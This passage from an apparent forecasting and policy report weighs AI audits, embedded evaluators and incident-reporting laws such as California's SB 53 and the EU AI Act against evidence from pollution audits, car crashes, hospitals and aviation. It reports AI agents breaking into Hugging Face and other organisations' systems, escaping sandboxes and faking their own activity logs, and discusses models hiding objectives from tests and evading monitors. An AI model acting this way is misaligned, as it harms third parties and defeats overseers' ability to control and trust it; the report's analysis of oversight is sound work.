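| Car emissions tests | Usually the car maker | Laboratory, with a known procedure | No approval to sell the car |

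These cases suggest that a required test changes conduct when the tester doesn't depend on the firm, the firm can't prepare specially for the test, the test resembles ordinary operation, and a bad result hurts the firm. The evidence for this list is much weaker than the evidence for any single study's findings, because the cases differ in many other ways and no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

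The car tests also show why a severe penalty can't make up for a poor test. A maker couldn't sell a car that failed, so it had a strong reason to pass but no particular reason to make the car cleaner on the road. If legislators attach a heavy penalty to an AI evaluation that developers can prepare for, scores may improve without any change in the models.

### Who chooses and pays the AI evaluator

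AI companies still choose and pay their auditors, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers usually give outsiders access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public learns. Under Illinois's new audit requirement, each large developer hires its own auditor, as Facebook did for the privacy assessments required by a federal order. Even an auditor with no other financial interest in the developer will probably want to be hired again the next year.

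AI evaluators may report more reliably, partly because there are few of them and their reputations matter. A nonprofit such as METR would lose most of its influence if it were caught slanting a report. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a concentrated market, even when the audited firms hire them. But they add that, judging by recent American experience, concentration doesn't keep reporting reliable unless a regulator also oversees the auditors.

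Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A new nonprofit body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, giving regulators a check similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat. But the proposal only calls for urgent exploration of alternatives to developers paying their auditors. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from a larger market for audits, so their case for audits deserves some caution. Their account of how much control developers have over evaluations is more credible, because it reflects badly on current evaluations, including some by their own employers.

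Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy for AI developers. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and any of them could measure pollutants in wastewater. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and a random draw might pick one without the right skills. A regulator could instead choose from a short list of qualified evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. As in Gujarat, the audited company would then neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly, so it could not use either to reward a favourable report.

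### Access and time

Most outside evaluators of AI models have tested them by sending questions or tasks through the same kind of interface that customers use, usually before release. This can show how a model responds, but little about how the developer uses it internally. The attack on Hugging Face started during OpenAI's internal testing, so an evaluator who saw only the models offered to customers would have had little chance of preventing it.

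An embedded assessment gives evaluators access much like an employee's, including to internal systems, documents and staff, usually at the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two that had taken place by August 2026 and makes recommendations.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
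| Evaluators | One person from METR | Staff of METR and Redwood Research | A team with all the skills needed, from several organisations if necessary |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site | Continuous |
| Subject | Some of the systems that monitor internal AI agents | The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Monitoring, limits on what agents can do, and the models' own behaviour |
| Access | Employee-like access to the systems under review | No chance to query the model involved, and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data | The same as for employees doing similar work, unless the developer gives a specific reason |

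The METR evaluator at Anthropic attacked the monitoring systems to see what they would miss, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. This is good evidence that an outsider with access can find problems that staff have missed. At OpenAI, the investigators had so much material and so little time that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A forecaster can compare the time an evaluator gets with the time the work would properly take, the same kind of comparison that exposed the cheap audits in Gujarat.

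In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe his promise as an ongoing arrangement. Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

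Because of these promises, a law that only required embedded evaluators would probably change little at Anthropic or OpenAI. It could still make a difference by setting terms of access that the companies couldn't narrow after a bad report.

Developers have reasons to want narrow terms. Evaluators may see trade secrets or uncover misconduct, and their notes could be used as evidence in court. This last risk must look larger to OpenAI now that California is suing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards such as vetting the evaluators, supervising their work and limiting what they can take off site. Some of these safeguards also make it easier for the developer to steer the assessment. For example, a supervisor who is there to protect trade secrets also learns which systems the evaluator finds suspicious.

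A developer that knows the date of an assessment can prepare for it, much as a plant in Gujarat could run its boiler more gently on the day of an audit. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as an option but recommend that evaluators be present continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. The developer then has no single day to prepare for. Continuous assessment also suits a technology that changes quickly, since Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

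The drawback is that an evaluator who spends a year among a developer's staff may come to see problems as they do, or avoid a conclusion that would end the arrangement. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason for optimism, since the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about a day at a plant on each visit. Rotating evaluators between developers would reduce the risk, though they would have less experience with each one. Gujarat's three-year limit was meant to rotate auditors between plants in the same way.

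Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels infeasible for now. A forecaster should therefore not assume that an audit law passed in 2027 would expose a developer determined to hide something.

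### What a bad result obliges

AI evaluations are weakest at making developers act on the results. The audit duty in Illinois, for example, doesn't require a developer to withhold a model because of an auditor's findings. Embedded evaluators have even less formal power, and OpenAI apparently didn't need METR's or Redwood's approval to resume training in October. European law goes further in principle, because it requires developers to reduce severe risks and lets the AI Office fine those that don't.

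Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and decide what goes into them. The developer could only redact sensitive information. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish a plan saying which recommendations it would adopt. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government agency. These measures would make a bad result embarrassing and hard to ignore, but they would not oblige the company to stop anything, so their effect would depend on how much the board, customers and regulators cared.

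Three links from the earlier chain for company D show how much this could matter. The first row below has their original probabilities, and the other rows have altered ones.

| Change to the law | Detects the flaw | Reaches the executive | Changes the decision | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 27% |
| More tests of the same kind | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 29% |
| A failed test delays release until the evaluator approves the fix | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 49% |
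| The same delay, but D starts preparing for the test | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 32% |

The new numbers are also invented, but the pattern fits the evidence from factories and cars. Extra tests add little if nobody has to act on the results. A binding consequence adds much more, though D's efforts to pass the test could cancel most of that gain. Legislators who want an evaluation to decide whether D may release a model therefore also need to protect the evaluator's independence and keep the details of the test from D.

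### What tests of behaviour can establish

Tests that only observe what a model does may be unable to verify some safety claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues this about claims that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive people. Models may behave differently during tests, and a model that hid an aim throughout a test would produce the same results as a model without that aim.

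Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws and other governance documents with the access that independent evaluators normally get. In each of their seven main cases, this access was too limited to check every kind of claim. They put California's SB 53 in the worst category because they think that checking claims about catastrophic risk would require inspecting the model's internals. They acknowledge that these ratings depend on judgement. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of an earlier, vetoed bill, although the act has its own penalties.

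The gap matters more for forecasting safety than for forecasting compliance. A large developer can publish and follow its safety framework, as SB 53 requires, without proving that its models have no hidden objectives. So a forecaster can expect the developer to comply without expecting compliance to reveal a hidden objective.

However, the paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular capability. The law at D concerns a claim of this kind, namely whether a model's safeguards let through usable help with biological weapons. If testers get such help, they have shown that the flaw exists. A pass is weaker evidence, but it still lowers the chance of a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and the test catches 60%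 of such flaws and raises no false alarms. After a pass, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 9%. If the test caught only 10% of flaws, which may be closer to the truth for hidden objectives, the chance would fall only to 18%.

Evaluators can also examine the developer's precautions instead of trying to prove what aims a model has. They can check whether monitors detect a harmful action, whether an agent can bypass its restrictions, and whether anyone responds to an alarm. Good precautions limit the damage even if a model has an aim that nobody has detected. METR tested part of Anthropic's precautions in March. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to cover three areas, two of which concern precautions. Seth and Sankarapu's objection still applies to the third, the models' own behaviour.

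Seth and Sankarapu propose giving evaluators evidence from inside the model. They cite a study of linear probes, simple statistical classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use, and then most flagged answers would be honest. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 97% of them would flag about 1,096 of every 100,000 answers, and only 97 of those, or about one in eleven, would be deceptive. Evaluators would have to investigate all of them. They would also need access to the model's internals, which independent evaluators rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu say that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

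## Evidence on mandatory incident reporting

Evaluations and audits are meant to find problems before they cause harm, while incident reports describe problems that have already appeared. Legislators want these reports because the authorities can limit the damage if they are warned in time, other companies can learn to avoid the same failure, and a company that has to report its failures may take more care to prevent them.

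These aims require different kinds of report. A warning can be short but has to arrive within hours or days, while a lesson for other companies needs technical detail and can arrive months later. Deterrence depends on how serious the consequences of a report are for the company that files it, and serious consequences give staff a reason to write down as little as possible.

In the summer of 2026, one AI developer's public disclosure led another to find incidents of its own. According to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager told California legislators that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in had led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had only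 filed a confidential report. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention other developers.

### Where reports get lost

| Step | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices the incident | Nobody is watching the right system | Anthropic found its three cases only by going back through old logs |
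| The rule covers the incident | The wording leaves it out, or staff think it does | Hospital staff did not regard most unreported harm as reportable |
| The company reports in time | The report waits for data or for lawyers | Tesla reported some crashes months late |
| The report is complete | It omits the worst part | Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Someone acts on it | Nobody investigates or changes anything | Hospitals investigated few of the harmful events they recorded |

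Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company notices 80% of its incidents, the law covers half of those, 90% of the required reports arrive on time, 70% of those are complete, and officials act on 60% of the complete ones. Officials would then act on 15% of all incidents. Widening the law to cover 95% of the incidents the company notices would raise this to 29%. But if the extra reports overwhelmed officials and they acted on only 40% of the complete ones, the figure would be 19%. Other industries offer better evidence on the separate steps.

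### Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and send an update after ten days. A crash counted as serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The duty applied if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not it was at fault. Fines could reach about $23,000 a day, with a cap of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

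Like an AI reporting law, the order applies to a small number of technology companies whose products change quickly. But these companies have much less room than AI developers would to argue about whether an incident must be reported, because it is easy to tell whether an airbag inflated.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, on time, but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day update.

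Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but it did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, the criticism is more persuasive than the finding about intent.

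NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. The other consequences were much worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash, the chief executive resigned in November 2023, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff that December. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

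Any robotaxi company that followed these events had a strong reason to file complete reports. But much of the damage to Cruise started with the loss of its permits, and an AI developer in California does not need a permit to train or test a model. A developer that filed an equally misleading report might therefore be fined but not suspended.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has generally made its crash descriptions public. It also publishes how many miles its cars have driven, so outsiders can calculate crash rates. This openness helps Waymo commercially, because the company says its cars injure people less often than human drivers do. But in 2022 it sued the Department of Motor Vehicles to keep parts of its permit application secret, including details of how its cars handle emergencies.

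Tesla has disclosed less under the same order. When it started a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, it withheld the crash descriptions from the public as confidential business information. That August, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the cause was a fault or indifference to the deadline.

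NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash and no longer have to send the ten-day update. They have to report minor crashes of driverless cars only if the property damage exceeds $1,000. They no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because a vehicle was towed. The longer deadline makes the order less useful as a warning, but it may make first reports more accurate. Because the thresholds changed, a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 doesn't show that driving became safer.

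California's requirements for an AI incident report are lighter than NHTSA's original ones. Under SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It is unclear whether that ban would apply to an omission like Cruise's.

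### What hospitals miss

Finding out how many incidents go unreported requires counting them independently of the reports. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for hospitals. Doctors reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and identified cases in which care had harmed the patient. Investigators then asked the hospitals which of these cases had been entered in their internal reporting systems.

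Staff had reported 14% of the events, according to results published in 2012. They did not report another 61% because they did not think those events were reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Misunderstandings about what counted as reportable therefore explain about 70% of the missing reports, far more than carelessness or concealment when staff knew they should report.

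A follow-up published in July 2025, which reviewed patients from October 2018, found that hospitals had still failed to capture half of the harmful events. Staff often didn't regard the missed events as harm, or said that recording them wasn't standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture and made improvements after even fewer. Two reviews so far apart are not enough to establish a trend.

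Medical harm is easier to recognise in one respect, because the patient is in the hospital and has a medical record. An AI agent can cause harm in another company's systems without its developer having any record of the harm. However, an AI developer can store everything its agents do and search it later, as Anthropic did. The hospital figures are a reason not to assume that a developer's reports include most of its incidents, but a forecaster can't apply the hospital reporting rate to an AI developer.

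### Protecting people who report

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975 to share safety lessons, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, took over in 1976. Its analysts remove identifying details before they share a report or add it to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension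 if the FAA has found no other violation in the past five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports. Because the scheme is voluntary, this is good evidence that protection encourages people to report. It doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. NASA also warns that the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

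SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but more narrowly than aviation's protections do. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from an earlier version. The employee must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has broken the act's disclosure rules. An engineer who reported a small break-in that probably wouldn't lead to a catastrophe might not be protected under SB 53, though other California law protects employees who report suspected legal violations. Large developers must also let the staff covered by SB 53 raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

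The person who knows about an AI incident is usually not the one who would pay the fine. A pilot who reports a mistake gets personal protection, while an AI engineer who reports one may expose their employer to a penalty. Legislators could offer companies immunity for incidents they report promptly. That would probably bring in more reports, but it would weaken deterrence, particularly if the immunity applied even when the company had been reckless.

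Anonymizing reports is also harder when there are only a few developers. A report about "an airline pilot landing at a busy airport" could concern thousands of people, but almost everyone in the industry could identify the company in a report about "a developer whose agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models".

### Breach notification and identity theft

The best evidence on whether disclosure duties reduce harm comes from data breach laws. In 2003, California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Most other states followed at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses this variation to compare changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't yet.

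*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) estimates that state laws requiring organizations to disclose data breaches cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. It uses complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends, which makes its evidence much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. But states did not adopt their laws at random, and many victims never complain to the commission.

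Some errors would make the laws look less effective than they were. A notice might prompt a victim to check their accounts, discover a theft and complain. A company with customers in every state might improve its security everywhere after one state passed a law, which would also reduce identity theft in the comparison states. Even so, 6% is a modest effect for a duty that nearly every state adopted.

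The laws could have worked by making companies more careful or by helping people protect themselves, for example by cancelling a stolen card. SB 53 can't help people protect themselves, because its reports are confidential. No California rule requires AI developers to tell the public about escaped models, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. A forecaster who used 6% as a starting point for SB 53's effect on harm should therefore consider whether a confidential report would worry a company as much as a letter to its customers.

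### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that the company reports. Suppose company D has 40 incidents in one year and reports 25% of them, then has 30 the next year and reports 60%. Its reports rise from 10 to 18, an increase of 80%, although its incidents fall by 25%. Someone who saw only a headline about the rise might conclude that the law had failed.

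In June 2022, NHTSA published the first data from its reporting order, which covered 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Of these, 273 involved Teslas. But Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, while many other makers rely on customers or the police to report crashes to them. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers, partly for this reason and partly because they weren't adjusted for the number of cars each company had on the road or the distance driven. Similarly, an AI developer with better monitoring than its rivals could look more dangerous because it detects more incidents.

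A forecaster can tell the two explanations apart with a second source. Suppose D reports 20 incidents and outside researchers independently find 10, 4 of which D also reported. If D reported the same share, 40%, of all its incidents, the total would be 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. The true number is probably higher, since incidents that outsiders can see are usually also the easiest for D to notice.

This method is difficult to apply to OpenAI because outsiders can see so little. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and outside researchers had discovered fewer on their own.

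Severity also helps a forecaster distinguish better reporting from a rise in incidents. A company finds it harder to hide an incident that shuts down someone else's service than one that wastes some of its own computing. If reports of minor incidents double while reports of severe ones stay the same, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If both double, the forecaster should suspect more incidents, after allowing for growth in the company's use of agents that year.

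### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

SB 53's duty to report had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but California's Office of Emergency Services decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in.

A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", which the act defines in four parts, according to Counsel Stack. The short quotations in the table come from that definition.

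| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that "results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The right kind of event, but no sign of harm on the required scale |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
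| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside certain evaluations | Open to argument |

Under the act, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The break-in was therefore of a listed kind, but it did much less damage than the definition requires.

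Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, agreed at the August hearing that the event had not met the threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement explained how the office had applied each part of the definition.

The strongest case for a duty to report rests on the fourth part. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive their developer. The fourth part, and only that part, excludes "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion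 doesn't apply.

The developer would still have to accept that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the act doesn't explain. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to pass a test were nowhere near killing 50 people, while a critic could argue that agents able to attack another company and falsify their records had shown the abilities that make a catastrophe more likely. The developer decides first which argument to accept, and if it files a report it has to state why the incident qualifies, which its lawyers will rarely want to do.

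Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in.

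A law that requires reports only after serious harm can't provide much early warning. Aviation's scheme covers near misses because they reveal the same weaknesses as crashes but happen far more often. SB 53 covers near misses only through the fourth part of its incident definition, so a developer wouldn't have to report an agent that broke into a hospital's network and left before anyone got hurt, unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that met that part's test.

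Another gap is that SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents only when they involve frontier models. It encourages reports about less powerful models but doesn't require them. Anthropic's witness told the hearing that one of the models in the company's three incidents was not a frontier model. Mission Local also reported that the act did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or a break-in at a German website in May that Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents.

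Anyone forecasting in June whether OpenAI would report its next break-in on time should therefore have first checked whether SB 53 would require a report. If the law doesn't require one, OpenAI's honesty and the size of the fine matter little. The forecast also needed a rule for how it would be scored in that case. The forecast "OpenAI files every report that SB 53 requires" could have come true in July with no report filed. A forecast that "OpenAI tells the state about its next break-in within 15 days" would have tested something closer to the law's purpose.

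Several proposals would close part of the gap. The Governor of California wants to expand incident reporting, and OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring for break-ins during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Ziosi writes that California still has to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

### The same event under European law

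Herbosch (2026) says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the break-in.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. Under this wording, an attack on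 another company's working systems can be reportable even if nobody is injured.

The same wording could exclude a later event that is equally worrying, because "serious" has no fixed threshold. A developer could argue that an agent that got into a company's systems but did little there caused no serious harm, even though the intrusion may show that the developer can't contain its models.

Whether the Act applies may also depend on a model's stage of development. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. According to KQED, OpenAI said the July attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. If a future attack involved only an unreleased model, its developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The AI Office could reply that an attack on a real company was no longer just testing,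 or that the Code covers a model's whole development. No court has settled the question, which matters because developers do much of their riskiest testing on unreleased models.

OpenAI's report to the AI Office is only weak evidence that the European reporting requirement works. The office couldn't yet impose fines when the break-in happened in July, and OpenAI also described the event publicly, which no law required, so it might have told European officials without the requirement. A better test would be an incident that the victim hadn't noticed and the developer could have kept quiet.

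### What California has received

California has not published how many incident reports it has received under SB 53. At the August hearing, the committee chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's event had not met the threshold, but he gave no number. Bauer-Kahan had said earlier that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

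Snow also said that the public knew about the summer's incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily. His office had since briefed developers on what SB 53 requires and planned further meetings. Bauer-Kahan thought the voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than what it would get under SB 53. If so, companies are already likely to tell the state about a well-known break-in even without a legal duty, and a reporting duty would add more for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

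The portal's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how developers and members of the public can submit reports but doesn't give the number who have. Cal OES must send the legislature and governor its first annual summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will contain anonymised totals for the incidents Cal OES has reviewed.

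A total of zero for 2026 would be hard to interpret. It could mean that no incident met the definition, that developers failed to notice some that did, or that they noticed them and did not report them. The total would include the Hugging Face break-in only if OpenAI reported it voluntarily and the office chose to count it.

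## Applying evidence from other firms to one developer

Most of the evidence on audits and incident reports comes from factories, hospitals, airlines and car makers. A forecaster who applies it to OpenAI has to explain why a measure that worked in those settings would also work at OpenAI. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) complains that people confuse three claims: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good experiment shows only that the policy worked where the researchers tested it.

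### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters usually start with a *reference class*, a set of past cases judged similar enough to supply a starting probability. But every company belongs to many classes, and statistics alone can't settle which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether OpenAI will carry out a new safety duty. OpenAI is an American business under regulation, and when the Environmental Protection Agency checked three of its important rules, between about 40% and 65% of facilities complied. OpenAI also signed the White House commitments, and the 16 companies that did so met a little over half of the indicators on average. OpenAI itself scored 83%. The starting probability could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 83%.

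A narrower reference class contains cases that are more like the developer in question, but fewer of them. If half of 400 factories comply with a rule, the standard error of that rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400), or 2.5 percentage points. If two of four AI developers comply, the standard error is 25 percentage points.

Official guidance tends to recommend looking at similar cases without saying what makes them similar. The US Department of Education told schools to look for successful trials in "school settings similar to yours", which Cartwright considers vague and generally bad advice. She also criticises the analysts of a housing experiment, who wrote that their results applied only to families with similar homes, neighbourhoods and reasons for moving. They gave no systematic grounds for that list, which left out the cities where the families lived.

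A forecaster can calculate the starting probability from several reference classes. If the results are close, the choice of class hardly matters. If they are as far apart as 40% and 83%, the forecaster has to ask what produced each rate. Ignorance of the rules may explain some of the facilities' violations but would rarely explain OpenAI's, and the White House scores mostly reflect publication. Neither rate is therefore a good guide to whether OpenAI would comply with a duty that would delay a release.

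### What else has to be present

A policy rarely produces its effect alone. Cartwright and Hardie (2012), in *Evidence-based policy*, call the other things it needs *support factors*. Their short summary of the book, *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright 2012), gives the example of smaller school classes, which raised reading scores in Tennessee but not in California. California introduced them quickly and on a large scale, so schools had to hire less experienced teachers and take rooms away from other useful activities. It lacked two support factors that were present in Tennessee, good teachers and spare rooms.

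They call looking for such factors horizontal search. Vertical search means describing the policy in more general terms to find what would play the same part elsewhere. A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, gave mothers food and taught them how to feed their children. Malnutrition fell, but a copy of the programme in Bangladesh had little success. Men did the shopping there, and in a sizeable minority of households the mother-in-law was in charge, so the policy should have been "teach whoever controls the food" instead of "teach the mother". Families also often replaced the child's usual meal with the project's food and gave that meal to someone else.

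The same questions apply to the reformed audits in Gujarat, which made auditors more honest and reduced pollution. The table lists these questions for OpenAI and the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028.

| Support factor | Gujarat after the reform | OpenAI under the Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor can afford to report bad news | The plant neither chose nor paid the auditor | Weak: OpenAI will hire its auditor, though the auditor has a reputation to protect |
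| Someone checks the auditor's work | Engineers repeated a fifth of the readings | Doubtful: a body to audit the auditors is still only a proposal |
| The auditor can observe the problem directly | Auditors measured smoke and wastewater themselves | Doubtful: OpenAI controls access to its logs and models |
| A bad report is costly | The regulator could close the dirtiest plants | Weak: fines are small, and a bad audit doesn't stop a release |
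| The firm can fix the problem | The dirtiest plants were able to cut pollution | Mixed: OpenAI has money and staff, but it missed its agents' attack on Hugging Face until the victim told it |

Given these answers, a forecaster should start from the results of Gujarat's old audit system, in which auditors falsely passed 29% of readings, rather than from the improvement after the reform.

Vertical search also shows that OpenAI would keep some power over the audit even if a central fund paid the auditor, as in Gujarat, because OpenAI could restrict what the auditor saw. A law that copied this payment arrangement without guaranteeing access might repeat the mistake made in Bangladesh.

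A policy can work despite a missing factor, since something else may serve the same purpose. In *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) advise forecasters to look for such substitutes, for "derailers" that would stop a step from working, and for safeguards against those derailers. In one of their examples, a child-protection service replaced managers' reviews of case files with conversations between managers and social workers. A lack of time to act on what the social workers learned could have been a derailer. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be an audit report that arrived a week before a major release, and a safeguard would be a release schedule that included time to fix the problems found.

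Cartwright and colleagues rate the evidence for each step as strong or weak instead of giving it a probability, because they think people often lack grounds for a number. They also warn that having no evidence for a factor is different from having evidence that it is absent. For example, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its auditor will see the raw logs. That should widen the forecast's range, but it doesn't justify assuming that the auditor will be refused access.

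### Reweighting the evidence

If researchers know how an effect varies with some feature of the firms, they can adjust the result for a new setting. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) call an effect transportable if researchers can work out what it would be in a new population from experiments elsewhere and observational data on the new population. They observe that scholars would rather list threats to a generalisation than state the assumptions that would permit it, because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism. The objection that "AI companies are different" is safe from criticism in the same way, but a forecaster has to say which differences would change the effect.

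In the simplest case, the adjustment is:

effect here = Σ (effect there in group z) × (share of group z here)

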